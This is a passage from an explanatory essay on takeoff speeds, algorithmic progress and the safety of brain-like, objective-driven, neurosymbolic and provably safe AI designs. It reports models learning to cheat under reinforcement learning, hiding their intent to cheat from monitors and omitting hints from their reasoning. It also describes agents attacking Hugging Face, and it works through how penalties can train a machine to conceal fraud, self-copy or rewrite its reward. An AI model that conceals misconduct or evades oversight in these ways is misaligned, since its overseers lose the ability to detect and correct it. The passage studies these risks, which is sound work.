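| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 15 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 150,000 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 15 |

Byrnes is near the top of the table. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2×10^22 FLOP, or about 2×10^13 FLOP per second over 30 years. In practice, he expects developers to use about ten H100s and training from scratch to adult level to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Ten H100s running at full speed for two weeks would do about 1.2×10^22 FLOP, so his figures are roughly consistent. One commenter, using a higher estimate of 3×10^23 FLOP for a human lifetime, calculated that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025.

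Memory is a limit as well as arithmetic speed. If each synapse corresponds to one stored byte, a brain's 150 trillion synapses need 150 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one brain would fill nearly 1,900 of them. Byrnes argues that much of the brain's physical detail does no useful computing, which would make the real requirement much smaller. Still, the memory requirement makes it considerably less plausible that a comparable system could run on a gaming GPU than in a large data center.

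The lifetime figure also covers only one successful run and leaves out the failed experiments researchers would have to run. A commenter asked why the comparison shouldn't be with evolution, which took an enormous number of lifetimes to produce the brain. People can search more intelligently than evolution, though nobody knows how much more.

The overhang doesn't depend on Byrnes's most extreme claim. If a new method needed 10,000 times as much computation as he thinks, training would take 2×10^26 FLOP, which is less than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. That is too much for hardware in a basement, but several companies could afford it.

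### The case for a gradual takeoff

The best-known case against a sudden jump is "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. If AI is valuable, many people will try to improve it and will use up the easy gains as they find them. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the economy by the time superintelligence arrives.

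He defines a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. A gradual takeoff would give people warning and weaker systems to practice on, but it would still be fast by ordinary standards.

Byrnes answers that takeoff would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the new method do impressive work but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he can't think of one that would. He grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but notes that people have sometimes overlooked valuable ideas for years. His examples are suitcases with wheels, Bitcoin and, more tentatively, nuclear chain reactions.

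The research group AI Impacts searched history for such jumps. It found ten events that clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. They also include the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, which were jumps mainly because people decided to build something much bigger. Because the researchers searched for dramatic cases, we can't use these counts to estimate how likely any particular technology is to jump. But the cases do show that jumps happen, and that a newly discovered physical process can cause one. Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm would be more like that kind of discovery than like a decision to build something bigger.

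In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a new method would work badly before it worked well. Its early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as the brain to match top experts. They would still be better than existing AI at some tasks, so companies with large clusters would use them. He therefore expects a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence.

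How long it would take to remove a thousandfold inefficiency depends on the pace of research. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability had been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, removing the inefficiency would take a little over six years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for models that catch up with earlier ones, which would cut the time to 1.7 to 2.5 years. But a reader of the version on LessWrong objected that the result depends heavily on a few inefficiently trained models, such as Grok 3. Both rates come from language models, and a different method might improve at another rate.

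Greenblatt thinks AlphaZero supports Byrnes's argument less than it seems to. He estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, would take 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers chose the best design at each scale. A company with enough spare chips might supply that quickly. But around the level of top experts, he expects AI to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

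Greenblatt also thinks developers could combine the new method with imitation, which would make it useful sooner and make the jump in capability more gradual. Byrnes doubts that this would help. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand, and Byrnes thinks a reflex to repeat Bob's words would interfere with her learning. He expects that an AI that still depended on imitation would do no better than a language model. Greenblatt replied that people do learn by imitation, whatever one calls it, and that developers only need some way to use human data. Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because combining methods has often worked in AI. The original AlphaGo, for example, learned from human games before playing against itself.

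Another commenter doubted that the brain's method has a simple core, because evolution builds things in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The method might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them might be very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes answered that such partial versions wouldn't be able to do anything language models can't, so outsiders would still see a sudden change. A third commenter compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies its parts may have nothing that works until the last one is in place.

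### Do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

The history of language models offers some evidence about how much gradual improvement a new method would need. If researchers made language models thousands of times more efficient through many small discoveries, a new method would probably need a similarly long effort, but it might mature faster if most of the gain came from a few big ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they removed key innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from innovations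 whose benefit grows with the amount of computation used, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that today's language models use.

Suppose, for example, that the old method needs k·C^1.2 FLOP to match what the new one achieves with C FLOP. The new method then reduces the compute needed by a factor of k·C^0.2, which grows about fourfold whenever C grows a thousandfold. Companies that buy more chips will therefore appear to be making algorithmic progress even if nobody has had a new idea.

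Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) draws on these findings to defend his expectation of a sudden takeoff. He estimates that, not counting the transformer with well-chosen settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training only about ten times more efficient. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to optimizing software for particular chips. For example, nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on one set of tests and cost about a 600th as much to train. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold reduction, better algorithms 5, software optimization 2.5 and better data 8.

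Byrnes concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows, so a new paradigm would not need decades of refinement. A brain-like learner would also depend less on carefully prepared data, and cheap training runs would let its developers experiment faster. Christiano made a similar point in 2018, guessing that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and other non-AI technology of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in three years. He used the idea to argue against undiscovered breakthroughs, while Byrnes uses it to argue that progress would be fast after a breakthrough.

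Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that the history is weak evidence. Commenters objected that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments may have been too small to detect some benefits, and that they left out dozens of newer techniques. A member of the team replied that many of those techniques came after the period the team studied. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a more recent example of dependence on scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, while Meta used 30.8 million on more powerful chips for its Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale.

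A method that works well only in large runs can look mediocre in a small laboratory, so people may overlook it until someone tries it on a big cluster. The improvement could then be abrupt. When the transformer appeared in 2017, companies still had to build most of the data centers that revealed its full advantage, and its progress took years. A successor could use data centers that already exist. But such a method would favor companies with large clusters, which does not fit well with Byrnes's picture of a small group with a few chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly finds that the evidence on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software can support either side, depending on one's other assumptions.

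Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100 equivalents would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. That estimate assumes that no larger group has built powerful AI first and that nobody is deliberately holding progress back. He gave about 10% to a broader possibility, a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. These are one critic's guesses, but they show that much of the worry remains even if one rejects the small-team scenario. A jump of two years' progress inside a large company would be less extreme than the one Byrnes expects, but it could still make safety tests designed for the previous system inadequate.

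## Would brain-like or hybrid systems be safer than language models?

If a new method replaces language models, its safety will depend on where its goals come from and how much of its workings people can see. Byrnes expects a brain-like successor to be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough in designing its motives. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the brain research company Numenta, thinks a machine modelled on only part of the brain would have no dangerous goals. LeCun and Marcus also expect their own designs to be safer than today's models. Nobody has built any of these systems at full scale, so all of these views rest mostly on argument.

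### What a successor might lose

Language models have some features that make them easier to keep safe, although developers mostly didn't choose those features for safety. The most important is that the models copy human habits. A model outputs its prediction of the next word, so if people in the training text usually answer a question politely, it tends to do the same, even without being rewarded for politeness.

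Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that a model picks up decent behavior along with the abilities it gains by copying. To show how large a share of its abilities that is, he invents probabilities that a network produces a hard mathematical proof: 10^-50 when untrained, 0.1% after learning from text, and 30% after all the later training. On a logarithmic scale, copying accounts for about 95% of the improvement.

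Later training can weaken the decency. Developers now use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes thinks this makes lying and cheating more common. He also thinks that turning a language model into a superintelligence would take so much of this training that little of the human influence would remain.

He thinks the effect has been small so far. In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he cited a finding that models trained this way rarely give an answer the original model wouldn't reach within about a thousand tries. He added that outside researchers may not know the companies' latest methods. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months later, which fits his worry better than his reassurance, though nobody has established which part of their training caused it.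 *How hard a problem is alignment* is more hopeful. Its author has become less worried over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, but still guesses that researchers have done only 10% to 20% of the work.

Developers can also read part of a model's reasoning, because the model works through hard problems in words before answering. METR drew on such reasoning when it investigated the July attack. But this record is incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. The same year, OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalized for writing down its intention to cheat learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

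Finally, developers stop adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. Customers therefore use the same model that the developers tested. A user can get it to misbehave in one conversation, but that doesn't change its behavior with other users.

### Byrnes's two-part brain

Brain-like AGI would probably keep none of these features. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his introduction to brain-like AGI safety (revised in January 2026), Byrnes explains how he expects it to work. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

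The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex. At first it produces useless outputs, such as random twitches, but it improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely specify its circuits in advance. It runs reflexes and sends the reward signals that teach the learning subsystem which results are good. Byrnes suggests that people and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts in the fall, while a person's brainstem rewards them for gaining social status.

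Genes can't attach a reward directly to an idea in the cortex, because the neurons that will come to represent it aren't fixed in advance. The steering subsystem therefore has its own crude senses. A mouse, for example, has a brainstem circuit that makes it run when a dark shape expands overhead, since the shape might be a hawk. But such a circuit can't detect debt or popularity. Anyone who wants a brain-like machine to care about something abstract, such as human welfare, has to find a way for a simple reward system to detect it.

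In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, calls Byrnes's account a "remarkable synthesis" of the research. But the account is a theory of the brain, and using it to predict how a future machine would behave requires a further argument.

In such a machine, a world model predicts what will happen, an actor proposes plans, and a critic estimates how much reward each plan will bring. Byrnes thinks that, for safety purposes, it would be more like MuZero than like a language model. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules in advance.

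This kind of machine can learn about people without picking up their habits. Byrnes imagines watching a man called Ahmed join a queue and get ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and will join only if it wants some. Most people also want to fit in, or feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, because their steering subsystem rewards them for it. Without such a reward, the machine would use what it learned about people, including how to please or deceive them, only to get what it wants.

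In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes says that an AI has only two practical ways to do impressive things. It can imitate people, or it can search for actions that bring about a desired result, which he calls consequentialism. Methods of the second kind are ruthless by default because they look for the best-scoring action and ignore anything the score leaves out. Experiments support this on a small scale. For instance, one program that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. But no experiment has shown that a much more capable system would act against its developers.

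### A reward that trains the wrong motive

Suppose a company wants its machine to make money, so it gives the machine one point for each dollar added to a bank account. This example comes from Byrnes, and the numbers are invented. At first the machine can only trade. It earns 1,000 points on a good day, and the reward seems to work.

Then the machine learns about loans. Borrowing $1 million immediately earns it a million points, although the company is no richer, and it can take out a new loan to cover each repayment. Hacking into the bank would earn even more. The reward was always for the balance rather than for honest profit, but this made no difference until the machine was clever enough to raise the balance without making a profit, so a company that tested it early would have seen only success.

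The obvious repair is to take points away when a supervisor catches the machine cheating. If a fraud gains g points, the chance of detection is d and the penalty is P, then the expected reward for the fraud is:

g − d·P

If fraud gains the machine 50 points and detection carries a penalty of 1,000, the expected reward is −50 when the chance of detection is 10% (50 − 100). But if the machine can cut that chance to 1%, the expected reward becomes 40 (50 − 10), so the penalty trains it to conceal the fraud. Even with a penalty ten times larger, the expected reward would be positive if the machine got the chance of detection below 0.5%.

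A machine rewarded for its visible behavior can score well either by not doing bad things or by not getting caught doing them, and Byrnes expects a capable learner to end up with the second motive. Developers of language models have the same problem, but they use rewards mostly to adjust habits the model already has, and they often penalize the model for drifting too far from those habits. If they optimize too hard for a flawed reward, the model tends to produce gibberish. In a brain-like machine, the reward has to build the abilities as well as the motives, so optimizing hard for a flawed reward could produce a very capable agent with a strange goal.

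Even a correct reward might not make the machine safe. The machine chooses a plan using the critic's estimate of the reward, and receives the actual reward only after acting. Usually it can then correct the estimate. But if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, the correction comes too late.

Continual learning makes supervision harder, because the machine's ideas and motives can change as it works. One common proposal is to have a weaker, trusted AI check a sample of a stronger one's decisions. Byrnes argues that if the stronger AI had spent six months building up a company, the checker couldn't judge one decision in a thousand without learning most of what the stronger AI had learned, and that learning might change the checker's motives too. He also says he wouldn't know how to make the weaker AI trustworthy in the first place.

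### Could a brain-like system be kind, as people are?

Human brains also run on rewards and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. Byrnes therefore thinks a truly brain-like machine should be capable of kindness, and he has built his research on that idea. In the interview he put the chance of doom at 90%, but he also said the human brain shows that an answer exists. He guesses that genes produce compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code.

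He is somewhat more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Evolution could influence human behavior only indirectly, by shaping drives that shaped what people learned to want, whereas programmers could write the machine's drives themselves. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend.

Byrnes worries that a machine could be intelligent without the drives that make people kind. High-functioning sociopaths can carry out elaborate plans and understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it, but ethics doesn't motivate them. Developers would have to include some drives, such as curiosity, for the machine to learn at all. They could leave out sympathy and guilt, which nobody knows how to program, and add a simple drive to make money. He therefore expects them to build a capable machine before they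 start looking for a way to make one kind.

So the disagreement is mostly about which parts of the brain developers will copy. A machine with human social motives would be much safer than one that cares only about a bank balance, but it might not be safe enough. Some people are less decent than others, and people's decency depends partly on living among others with about as much power as they have. A machine that thinks faster than people and can copy itself would not be in that position.

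One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that a model might learn how people invent things by imitating them, and also pick up their social instincts. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how that person's understanding changes, at least not well enough to apply the process to a subject missing from the training data.

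He also described a sealed data center in which millions of models try to develop new science for thousands of years. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever got results, the influence of human text would gradually fade and they would become more ruthless. If they used some other test, he thinks errors would accumulate. The reader thought such a system could probably work, but that developers would probably make it ruthless by accident. Neither had an experiment showing how long kindness copied from humans lasts under open-ended learning. Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, still expected superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough in alignment.

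Neuroscience might provide that breakthrough. In the 2024 roadmap "NeuroAI for AI Safety", Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and LeCun's co-author Zador, treat people as a model for safe AI because people usually cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore safely, work out what others mean and cooperate. The roadmap considers building detailed simulations of brains and bodies, training AI on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscience methods to look inside artificial networks. It also considers inferring the brain's training signals, which is close to what Byrnes wants to do.

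Some of this has experimental support. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to represent pictures more as a mouse's visual cortex does, and it became harder to fool with noise and deliberately altered images. But the experiment tested perception, not motives, and the circuits that interest Byrnes are deep in the brain and harder to record from. Research on the brain could also help people build the learning subsystem before anyone understands the steering subsystem. In the interview, Byrnes declined to describe some of his ideas about the next paradigm because he doesn't think the world is ready for it.

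### Hawkins's cortex without the old brain

Hawkins draws the opposite conclusion from a very similar picture of the brain. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex, the large outer part of the cortex, learns a model of the world that has no goals of its own, like a map that a general and a tourist can both use. Greed and the fear of death come from what he calls the old brain, which he says engineers don't have to copy. *A new theory of intelligence*, a review of the book, quotes him as saying that machines won't have human-like drives "unless we purposely put them there". According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, he told the writer Sam Harris that such machines carry some risk, but not an existential one.

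Evidence from brain injuries supports part of this. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients whose injuries had blunted their emotions but left their intelligence largely intact, so reasoning can survive when motivation is impaired. But these patients often made disastrous decisions or had trouble deciding at all. A cortex without drives may therefore be harmless partly because it would do little.

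Byrnes similarly replies in *Two subsystems* that even if a cortex is safe by itself, nobody plans to build one that way. An AGI will also need something that supplies its motives, and Hawkins says little about how to design that part. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins writes that the neocortex has no goals or values, but he identifies "we" with the neocortex and describes us as longing for a better future that the old brain might ruin. If the first claim is right, the longing must come from the old brain too.

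Another objection, which the review attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, is that a machine without goals would be rather pointless, and that instrumental convergence applies to a machine with any goal, whether or not it has human emotions.

A defender of Hawkins could propose limiting the machine to learning about the world and answering questions, with people deciding what to do with the answers. That would remove much of the danger. But the machine would still need some drive to decide what to study, because a learner with undirected curiosity might, in Byrnes's example, spend forever finding patterns in clouds. Customers would also have a strong incentive to let it act for them, as they already do with language models.

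The Thousand Brains Project has turned Hawkins's ideas into working software, an open-source system called Monty that learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them. Monty has learned to recognize 77 household objects in simulation, and it stores them as explicit three-dimensional models that researchers can examine. Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), a talk by Hawkins, lists continuous learning and minimal training data among the design principles. Monty therefore lacks a language model's fixed weights and copied human habits, although its knowledge is easier to read. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, the project says that Monty is still far from dangerous capabilities and argues that open development provides transparency and protects against concentrated power. These are reasonable arguments about who should control a system, but they don't address how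 to choose its goals.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun does say where the goals would go. The design in his 2022 paper has much the same parts as Byrnes's machine, including a world model, an actor and a learned critic. It also has a fixed "intrinsic cost", which works like a reward with the sign reversed. LeCun calls the general approach objective-driven AI. Before acting, the machine searches for the plan that minimizes:

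task cost + guardrail cost 1 + guardrail cost 2 + …

It calculates each cost from the world model's predictions. A kitchen robot's task cost might fall as dinner gets closer to being ready, while a guardrail adds an enormous cost to any plan that involves swinging a knife near a person.

LeCun contrasts this with a language model, whose restraint is a learned tendency that a clever user may be able to override with the right prompt. The robot would apply its guardrails to every plan, whatever the user said. Engineers could also read the list of guardrails, although the planning would happen in the world model's internal representations rather than in words.

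The guardrails are only as good as the predictions and definitions behind them, and "deceives a person" is much harder to define than "near a person". Searching also makes small errors more serious. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. A planner that considers a billion harmful plans will find about a thousand that pass, and if breaking the rule makes the task easier, it may choose one of them over a safe plan. In a detailed reply to LeCun's paper, Byrnes argues that it leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved because it doesn't explain what code would give the machine good motives.

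LeCun usually answers that engineers will improve guardrails through experience, as they did with jet engines. That is a good answer for household robots, because people would notice and survive their early failures, but it is weaker for a system that could hide a failure or do something irreversible.

Experiments support the planning part of his proposal. In 2025 Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, then adapted it with about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms that planned with it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. The researchers specified each goal with pictures of the desired result. They did not test whether guardrails would restrain a planner capable of finding loopholes.

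### Rules that people can inspect

Marcus's neurosymbolic AI would have explicit rules inside the system. In his 2020 paper "The Next Decade in AI", he also called for reasoning, large stores of knowledge, and models of people and things that the system keeps up to date. A symbolic rule applies to every case that fits it, including cases unlike any in the training data. If the system does something wrong, an engineer can find the rule or fact it used and change it. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model's weights.

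In AlphaGeometry, a hybrid system that DeepMind published in 2024, a language model suggested additions to a geometry diagram, such as an extra line, and a symbolic program worked out what followed. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, in steps that a person could check. The programs that models wrote to describe the ARC-AGI-3 games offer a similar advantage, because a researcher can read them.

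But "harm" lacks the exact definitions that geometric terms have. A robot with an explicit rule against hurting people still needs a neural network to recognize a person, and the rule fails if the network makes a mistake. Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI* that a machine needs common sense to obey such a rule, because it has to know what counts as harm. Byrnes could accept that and still object that knowing what harm is doesn't make a machine try to avoid it. A system also gets harder to inspect as it grows. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, accumulated millions of statements, far more than anyone could check for dangerous combinations.

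A hybrid might keep more of a language model's safety features than the other designs. It could include a network with habits learned from human text, leave the network's weights fixed, and write its plans in a form people can read. This would depend on the design, since "neurosymbolic" covers many possible systems.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, goes beyond readable rules and proposes a mathematical guarantee that an AI will not cause specified harms. This would require a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification. People could then trust a plan or program without trusting the AI that wrote it, because they would only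 have to check the proof.

The guarantee holds only within the model. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of breaking the specification if the world model is right, δ the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and γ the chance of a harm that the specification leaves out. Then:

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ + γ

If ε is one in a billion but δ and γ are each 1%, the formula guarantees only that the chance is no more than about 2%, and a better proof would hardly lower that limit.

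Engineers have proved useful properties of real software. In 2009 a team finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and assumed that the hardware worked as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw through which many processors could leak data in ways their descriptions had left out. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 neurons.

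Those specifications covered things like memory access and the position of another aircraft. Specifying harm in general is much harder. A machine that makes DNA to order would need a rule against producing anything dangerous, and proving that it obeyed the rule might require a model of how any sequence could affect the human body. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that nobody has accurate enough models of such complicated systems.

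Supporters can begin with narrower rules, such as a list of forbidden sequences or limits on voltage in a power grid, and AI may help write the models and proofs. This approach could make many specific uses of AI safer, however the AI was built. It offers much less protection against a general agent that can act almost anywhere, because people can't list all the ways it might do harm.

### The designs side by side

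In the table, "tested" means experiments support a claim in at least some existing systems, and "argued" means the claim rests on reasoning alone.

| Design | Source of its goals | What people can inspect | Main claimed advantage | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Human text, then further training | Part of the reasoning, in words | Decent habits copied from people (tested, with serious lapses) | Rewards for success can teach cheating (tested) |
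| Brain-like AGI (Byrnes) | A reward function that programmers write | The reward code, but few of the thoughts it produces | A social reward could make it kind, as people are (argued) | Nobody knows how to write that reward (argued; flawed rewards misfire in small systems, tested) |
| Brain-inspired safety (NeuroAI roadmap) | Depends on the system; possibly training signals inferred from brains | Networks, using methods from neuroscience | Human-like robustness (tested for vision) and cooperation (argued) | Too little is known about the circuits behind social motives |
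| Cortex-like machine (Hawkins) | None in the cortex; designers must add them | Explicit models of objects (tested in Monty) | No inherited greed or fear of death (argued) | Any useful goal may lead to dangerous subgoals (argued) |
| Objective-driven AI (LeCun) | A task cost and fixed guardrails | The list of guardrails | Users can't talk it out of its guardrails (argued; only the planning is tested) | A capable planner may find loopholes (argued) |
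| Neurosymbolic AI (Marcus) | Explicit rules plus learned parts | Rules, facts and steps of reasoning | People can check and correct it (tested in geometry) | Terms such as "harm" still depend on fallible learned parts (argued) |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Any source, within a formal specification | The world model, specification and proof | Proven limits on specified harms (tested for small programs and networks) | Modelling the world and defining harm in general (argued) |

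## How soon could a different method arrive, and would a delay make it safer?

How long people have to prepare for one of these designs depends on how soon somebody gets it to work. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that this could happen about as soon as enthusiasts expect AGI from language models. He estimates the wait from the age of the last comparable advance, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law.

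### The Lindy calculation

Alexander asks how far back AGI would branch off from the path to today's models, whose landmarks he lists as neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning. LeCun and Marcus mostly object to the transformer and the language models built on it. The missing advance may therefore be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

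Suppose that nobody knows how long the gaps between such advances usually last, and that today is a random moment in the current gap. If the last advance is t years old, the chance that the next one takes more than s further years is:

t / (t + s)

If t years have passed since the last advance, the next one is more than s years away only when those t years make up less than t/(t + s) of the whole gap between the two. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in that gap, the probability of this is t/(t + s).

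The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than another three years for a different method is 9/12, or 75%. The chance of one arriving within three years is therefore 25%, which is what Alexander urges skeptics to allow. The median wait is nine years. Using deep learning's age of 16 years instead gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance of a different method within about five.

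The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance comparable to the transformer, or more than 48 years for one comparable to deep learning. Alexander mentions that the wait could be long but emphasizes the early dates. The table applies his formula to four of his landmarks.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of more than |
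|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

How soon a different method could arrive depends almost entirely on which past event the missing advance resembles, and the formula can't determine that. Someone who thinks AGI needs only another improvement like step-by-step reasoning should expect it soon, while someone who thinks researchers must start again from where the field was in the 1960s should expect to wait most of the century.

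### Is the rule any good?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law only for cases of real ignorance. He illustrates it with a traveler who knows nothing about geysers and finds a sign giving the time of the last eruption. If that was ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, one is very unlikely.

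The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993 and applied it to Broadway plays, the Berlin Wall and the human species. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves found a flaw in the usual derivation. The argument about random moments holds for someone who doesn't know how old a thing is. Once they learn its age, the prediction depends on how long things of that kind tend to last. If a lease runs for ten years and nine have passed, one year remains, but the formula gives a median of nine more years. Caves concludes that people should use the formula only when they can't identify any natural time scale.

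In 1996, for example, Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917. It gave them only about a 10% chance of a title by 2005. Assuming that every team had an equal chance each year would have given 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One win doesn't prove much, but the second calculation used something people knew about baseball.

People know something about AI research too. Alexander expects later discoveries to be harder, but thinks fields attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. If advances come at a constant average rate, a different formula applies. If they come once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years is 28%, close to Alexander's figure, but the chance of waiting more than 27 years is only 5%.

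A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, uses the same history to argue that a groundbreaking architecture is unlikely to appear soon. He points out that neural networks and the main methods of training them are old, and that the transformer is the only major innovation of the past decade. Yet one major innovation per decade implies a 26% chance of another within three years, so he and Alexander disagree less about the rate than about whether that chance is reassuring. Over a longer record, the gaps between 1967, 2010 and 2017 average 25 years, which lowers the chance to 11%.

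The Lindy formula is also only one of a family. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilizations might last, uses a version with an adjustable exponent. It cites Toby Ord's argument that many different mechanisms produce Lindy-like patterns, which makes them useful guides when little is known. With an exponent k, the chance of waiting more than s years becomes:

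(t / (t + s))^k

Alexander's version sets k to 1. For the transformer, setting k to 2 moves the 25% point to 1.4 years and the median to 3.7 years, while setting it to ½ moves them to 7 and 27 years. We don't know anything about AI that shows which value is right, and Alexander admits in his essay on sigmoids that he doesn't know what assuming such a distribution means for AI.

All of this makes 25% a reasonable guess, with a wide margin of error. It is enough to rule out certainty that no comparable advance will come for decades, but not enough to show that one is close.

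### Would the next advance be enough?

The calculation gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer. For AGI to follow, that advance must also supply everything language models lack. If it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, the combined chance is about 8%.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi thinks that a very capable mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that researchers have few of them. Demski expects researchers to remove the obstacles one at a time. He compares the work to whack-a-mole, where a player who misses can try again, whereas in AI safety the first miss might be fatal. Being able to retry is a good reason to expect steady progress, but it doesn't show how many obstacles there are.

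Alexander also assumes that companies would adopt a new method quickly. He thinks they have little reason to risk one while language models keep improving with more computation. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and the chips are now in place.

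Demski has some evidence that companies can change course. OpenAI added training on human feedback to produce ChatGPT in 2022, and used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason in 2024. After o1, he became less worried that the leading companies were too attached to one approach to innovate. But both changes added new training to the same kind of network. Unlike these changes, a completely different architecture might require a company to give up its existing models, software or customers.

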